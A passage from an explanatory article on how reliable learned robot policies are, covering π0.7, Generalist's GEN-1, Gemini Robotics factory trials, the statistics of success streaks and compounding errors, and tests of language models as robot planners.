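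Still, the policy adapted a delicate skill to a robot with a different reach and weight. If this works for other skills, companies can record demonstrations on cheap, light arms and use the recordings on industrial arms that are much harder to steer.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence also tested π0.7 on kitchen appliances that it had not deliberately taught the model to use. When someone told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job, Ai and colleagues report. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer".

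After several rounds of this coaching, the team used the spoken instructions to train the planning network that breaks a job into steps. The robot then did about as well by itself as it had with a coach. Nobody had to steer its arms, so teaching a new job this way could take much less work than teleoperation, but it only works if the robot can already do each step.

It is also unclear how new the task was. After a long search, the team found two of its own recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related footage in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't be sure which tasks the model has never seen. They argue that this hardly matters in practice, because a user only cares whether the robot can do the job. It matters more for a forecast, because if robots can only recombine what is in their data, they will struggle with jobs unlike anything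 that has been recorded.

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or familiar tasks with a new robot. It therefore fails at least twice as often in new situations, which is usually far too often for paid work.

### GEN-1: the same task, over and over

Generalist AI's GEN-1, also from April 2026, is the best evidence that a learned policy can be reliable. Generalist gives success rates for three tasks, comparing GEN-1 with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining:

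| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

Each GEN-1 result required only about one hour of robot data. GEN-0 had needed more than 550 hours of task data for its highest success rates, which were on other tasks. GEN-1's pretraining data consists of more than half a million hours from devices worn by people and includes no robot data. The model therefore has to learn both the task and the body it controls from that one hour.

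GEN-1 is also fast, folding a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds for GEN-0 and for Physical Intelligence's first model with identical boxes. It can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, partly because it practises and learns from its own attempts, so training a robot through slow teleoperation doesn't necessarily make it slow.

Between the two models, Generalist used more data, altered the pretraining, added reinforcement learning and changed how the model computes its movements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise in success rate from 64% to 99% came from scale. The company acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs would need even higher success rates.

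### How much a long run proves

Generalist also filmed GEN-1 working for long stretches without help, including 86 T-shirts in a row. Such a streak limits the failure rate in the same way that injury-free hours limit the injury rate. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate still possible at 95% confidence:

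p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The table applies this to Generalist's runs, using the minimum where the company gives only "over 200" or similar.

| Task | Successes in a row | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.4% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% |
| Servicing vacuum cleaners | 200 | 1.5% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% |

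A robot that folded one shirt a minute for eight hours could therefore still spoil about 16 of the 480. It would need to fold about 3,000 shirts in a row successfully to show that it fails less than once in a thousand.

These limits also assume that the company didn't choose its best run. A robot that fails on 1% of boxes has a 13% chance of handling 200 in a row without a mistake. If engineers film ten such runs, the chance that at least one is perfect is about 76%. Generalist doesn't say how many runs it filmed. A count of every success and failure over a period fixed in advance would be more convincing than a streak.

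A long run at one workbench is also weak evidence of how a robot will perform at others. GEN-1's tests cover repetition well but new surroundings poorly, while π0.7's do the opposite. Sunday's laundry trial comes closest to covering both, with only seven failures in 785 garments in unfamiliar homes, but it tested a single job in which a robot can usually try again.

### Fifty steps at 99%

Small risks of failure build up over a long job. If making dinner takes 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that they all succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. At 95% per step, it is only 8%. To finish dinner 99% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time, which is about one failure in 5,000 steps.

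The calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the job, but many don't. If the robot noticed and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand would ruin the dinner, and the chance of finishing would rise from 60% to 95%. Making a tenth as many mistakes would raise it by the same amount.

Generalist's GEN-1 can recover from some mistakes. When a washer slipped in its grip during a car-parts task, it sometimes put the washer down and picked it up again. Other times it used its other hand or pushed the washer partly into its slot to get a better hold. Generalist says these recoveries were well outside the training data. Mistakes that can't be undone, such as burning a sauce, are harder to recover from.

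Mistakes may also bunch together. If a few greasy pans cause most of the failures, more dinners will go perfectly than the formula predicts, but a restaurant with greasy pans will have many failures in one night.

### Tests by outsiders

Most of these numbers come from the companies that built the robots. Independent tests of robots are much rarer than independent tests of language models, because they require either a large simulation or a real robot and someone to put the objects back after every attempt.

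RoboArena, a research project, tries to reduce the testing needed by running a tournament. Volunteers run pairs of policies and judge which did better, which produces a ranking without testing every policy against every other on every task. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that this method suits robotics, partly because a company can't easily train for tasks that strangers choose. But a ranking shows only which policy is better. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time will usually beat one that succeeds 10% of the time, even though both fail too often to be useful in a kitchen.

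People have also found ways to cheat. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to judge policies on RoboArena but often left assigned evaluations unfinished. The ranking becomes misleading if judges can drop comparisons that are going badly for the policy they favour.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments, with self-driving cars as a notable exception. It also puts the failure rate on household tasks at about 88%, as Ticong reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Sunday's 99.1% success rate unless the tasks were very different. A single figure for "household tasks" isn't much use for comparing robots, because it depends heavily on which tasks are included and how much training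 the robot had for them.

### Factory trials

Factories are easier for robots than homes because the owner can keep the surroundings the same. Rivière and Denain estimate from interviews with roboticists that the best warehouse robots work more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Humanoids and other general-purpose robots aren't yet that reliable. In a one-hour uncut video, one of Figure's humanoids sorted parcels on a conveyor with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of a person's speed.

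In a trial at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, a wheeled humanoid from the British startup Humanoid moved totes for more than eight hours. It made 60 moves an hour and succeeded more than 90% of the time, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026).

At that rate the robot could fail up to six times an hour. If each failure takes a worker a minute to sort out, one worker could look after at most ten such robots full time. At 99% success, the same worker could in principle look after 100. A factory can therefore use an unreliable robot as long as its mistakes do little harm and someone is nearby to fix them. A small restaurant probably has no one to do this except the cook whose job the robot was supposed to do.

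In a newer trial, Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 used Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Parada introduced the model in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed (Infobae, *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba*, 2026). It succeeded 96% of the time. If that rate is per bracket and a tray holds ten, about a third of the trays would contain a mistake.

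Kanishka Rao, a director at Google DeepMind, said that closing the last 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Xiaomi's results suggested that each halving of the failure rate may need far more data than the one before. A better bin or a differently shaped tray might also get the robot to 99% at lower cost, though households usually can't make such changes as factories can.

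The 96% came after extra training for this job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the models improved greatly within a few weeks of such training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. That is a good result for transfer from laboratory to factory, but the task stayed the same.

The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, performed much better at some tasks than others. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced it in July as its first model to control a humanoid's whole body. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the Apollo robot succeeded 76.3% of the time at picking things up from a shelf but only 45.7% from the floor. With a more dexterous pair of hands, it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time and screwed one in 36% of the time. It used a dustpan successfully in 32% of attempts.

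Google DeepMind says version 2.5 raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the task. Even doubling the dustpan result would only bring it to 64%. Parada told reporters that developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. π0.7 matched the specialists on their own tasks, which suggests that the choice isn't always so stark. But nobody has yet shown a robot that is as reliable as GEN-1 and can also do the range of tasks a household would need.

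Speed is a smaller problem. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day, which at those speeds equals about two to seven hours of human work. That may be enough for folding laundry overnight, but not for cooking in a busy restaurant.

### Tasks that last for hours

Folding shirts all day is a series of short tasks, and the robot can forget each shirt once it is on the pile. But a robot cooking for an evening has to remember how long the rice has been on, which board touched raw chicken and who ordered the dish without nuts.

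π0.7 takes in at most six past images from each camera, one second apart, so its visual memory is only a few seconds long. It did as well as versions that the company had fine-tuned for tasks requiring memory, but those tasks are much shorter than an evening's work. Anything longer has to go into written notes or a separate planner.

A general language model is an obvious candidate for the planner because it can already write a sensible recipe and keep a list. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models supervise a robot. A VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement of a simulated arm, and the language model could accept, change or replace it.

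On 40 familiar kitchen tasks, every language model made the VLA perform worse. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model overall, lowered performance more than some older models did because it overrode the VLA too often. But on three new tasks at which the VLA always failed by itself, Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A planner seems most useful on tasks the robot can't do by itself, provided that it rarely intervenes in the others.

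The language models were poor at keeping track of where they were. Berman's team asked several to steer a real four-legged robot around a loop of office corridors, and all of them failed. Some wrongly inferred that the robot had turned into a corridor. In a simulated test, models had to plan a whole route in advance from a map. They learned a short L-shaped route after some practice, but on a longer one neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after 20 practice runs.

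The models also made little use of events from earlier in a task. When the team deleted all of the record except the first ten exchanges and the last few, only one model did significantly worse. This may be fine for putting a plate on a stove, but it is a bad sign for tasks that require a robot to remember what happened earlier.

Models have improved quickly since these tests in July, as the humanoid benchmark showed. Simple tools also helped a lot. A compass reading improved every model's navigation, and a pointer that gave the distance to whatever it touched in the image raised Mythos Preview's success rate at handling objects from 6% to 32%. Ordinary robot software can easily supply the information these tools provide.

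A planner also has to detect when a step is finished. Google's robot-reasoning model can identify such moments with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. That is precise enough to detect that a drawer is open, but if a mug fills in five seconds, stopping a second late spills a fifth of a mug of coffee.

A planner can be slower than the policy it directs. π0.7's image generator takes about 1.25 seconds to produce the next goal image, and the robot keeps following the old one in the meantime. Likewise, a language model can take several seconds to decide that the potatoes come next, as long as a faster policy keeps the pan from tipping over.

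Long tasks therefore look partly like an engineering problem. Hospital delivery robots already track their position with conventional mapping software, and engineers could give a language model the same map. A record of what is in each pan, and how long it has been there, is harder to supply because the robot has to detect most of this itself while using its hands.
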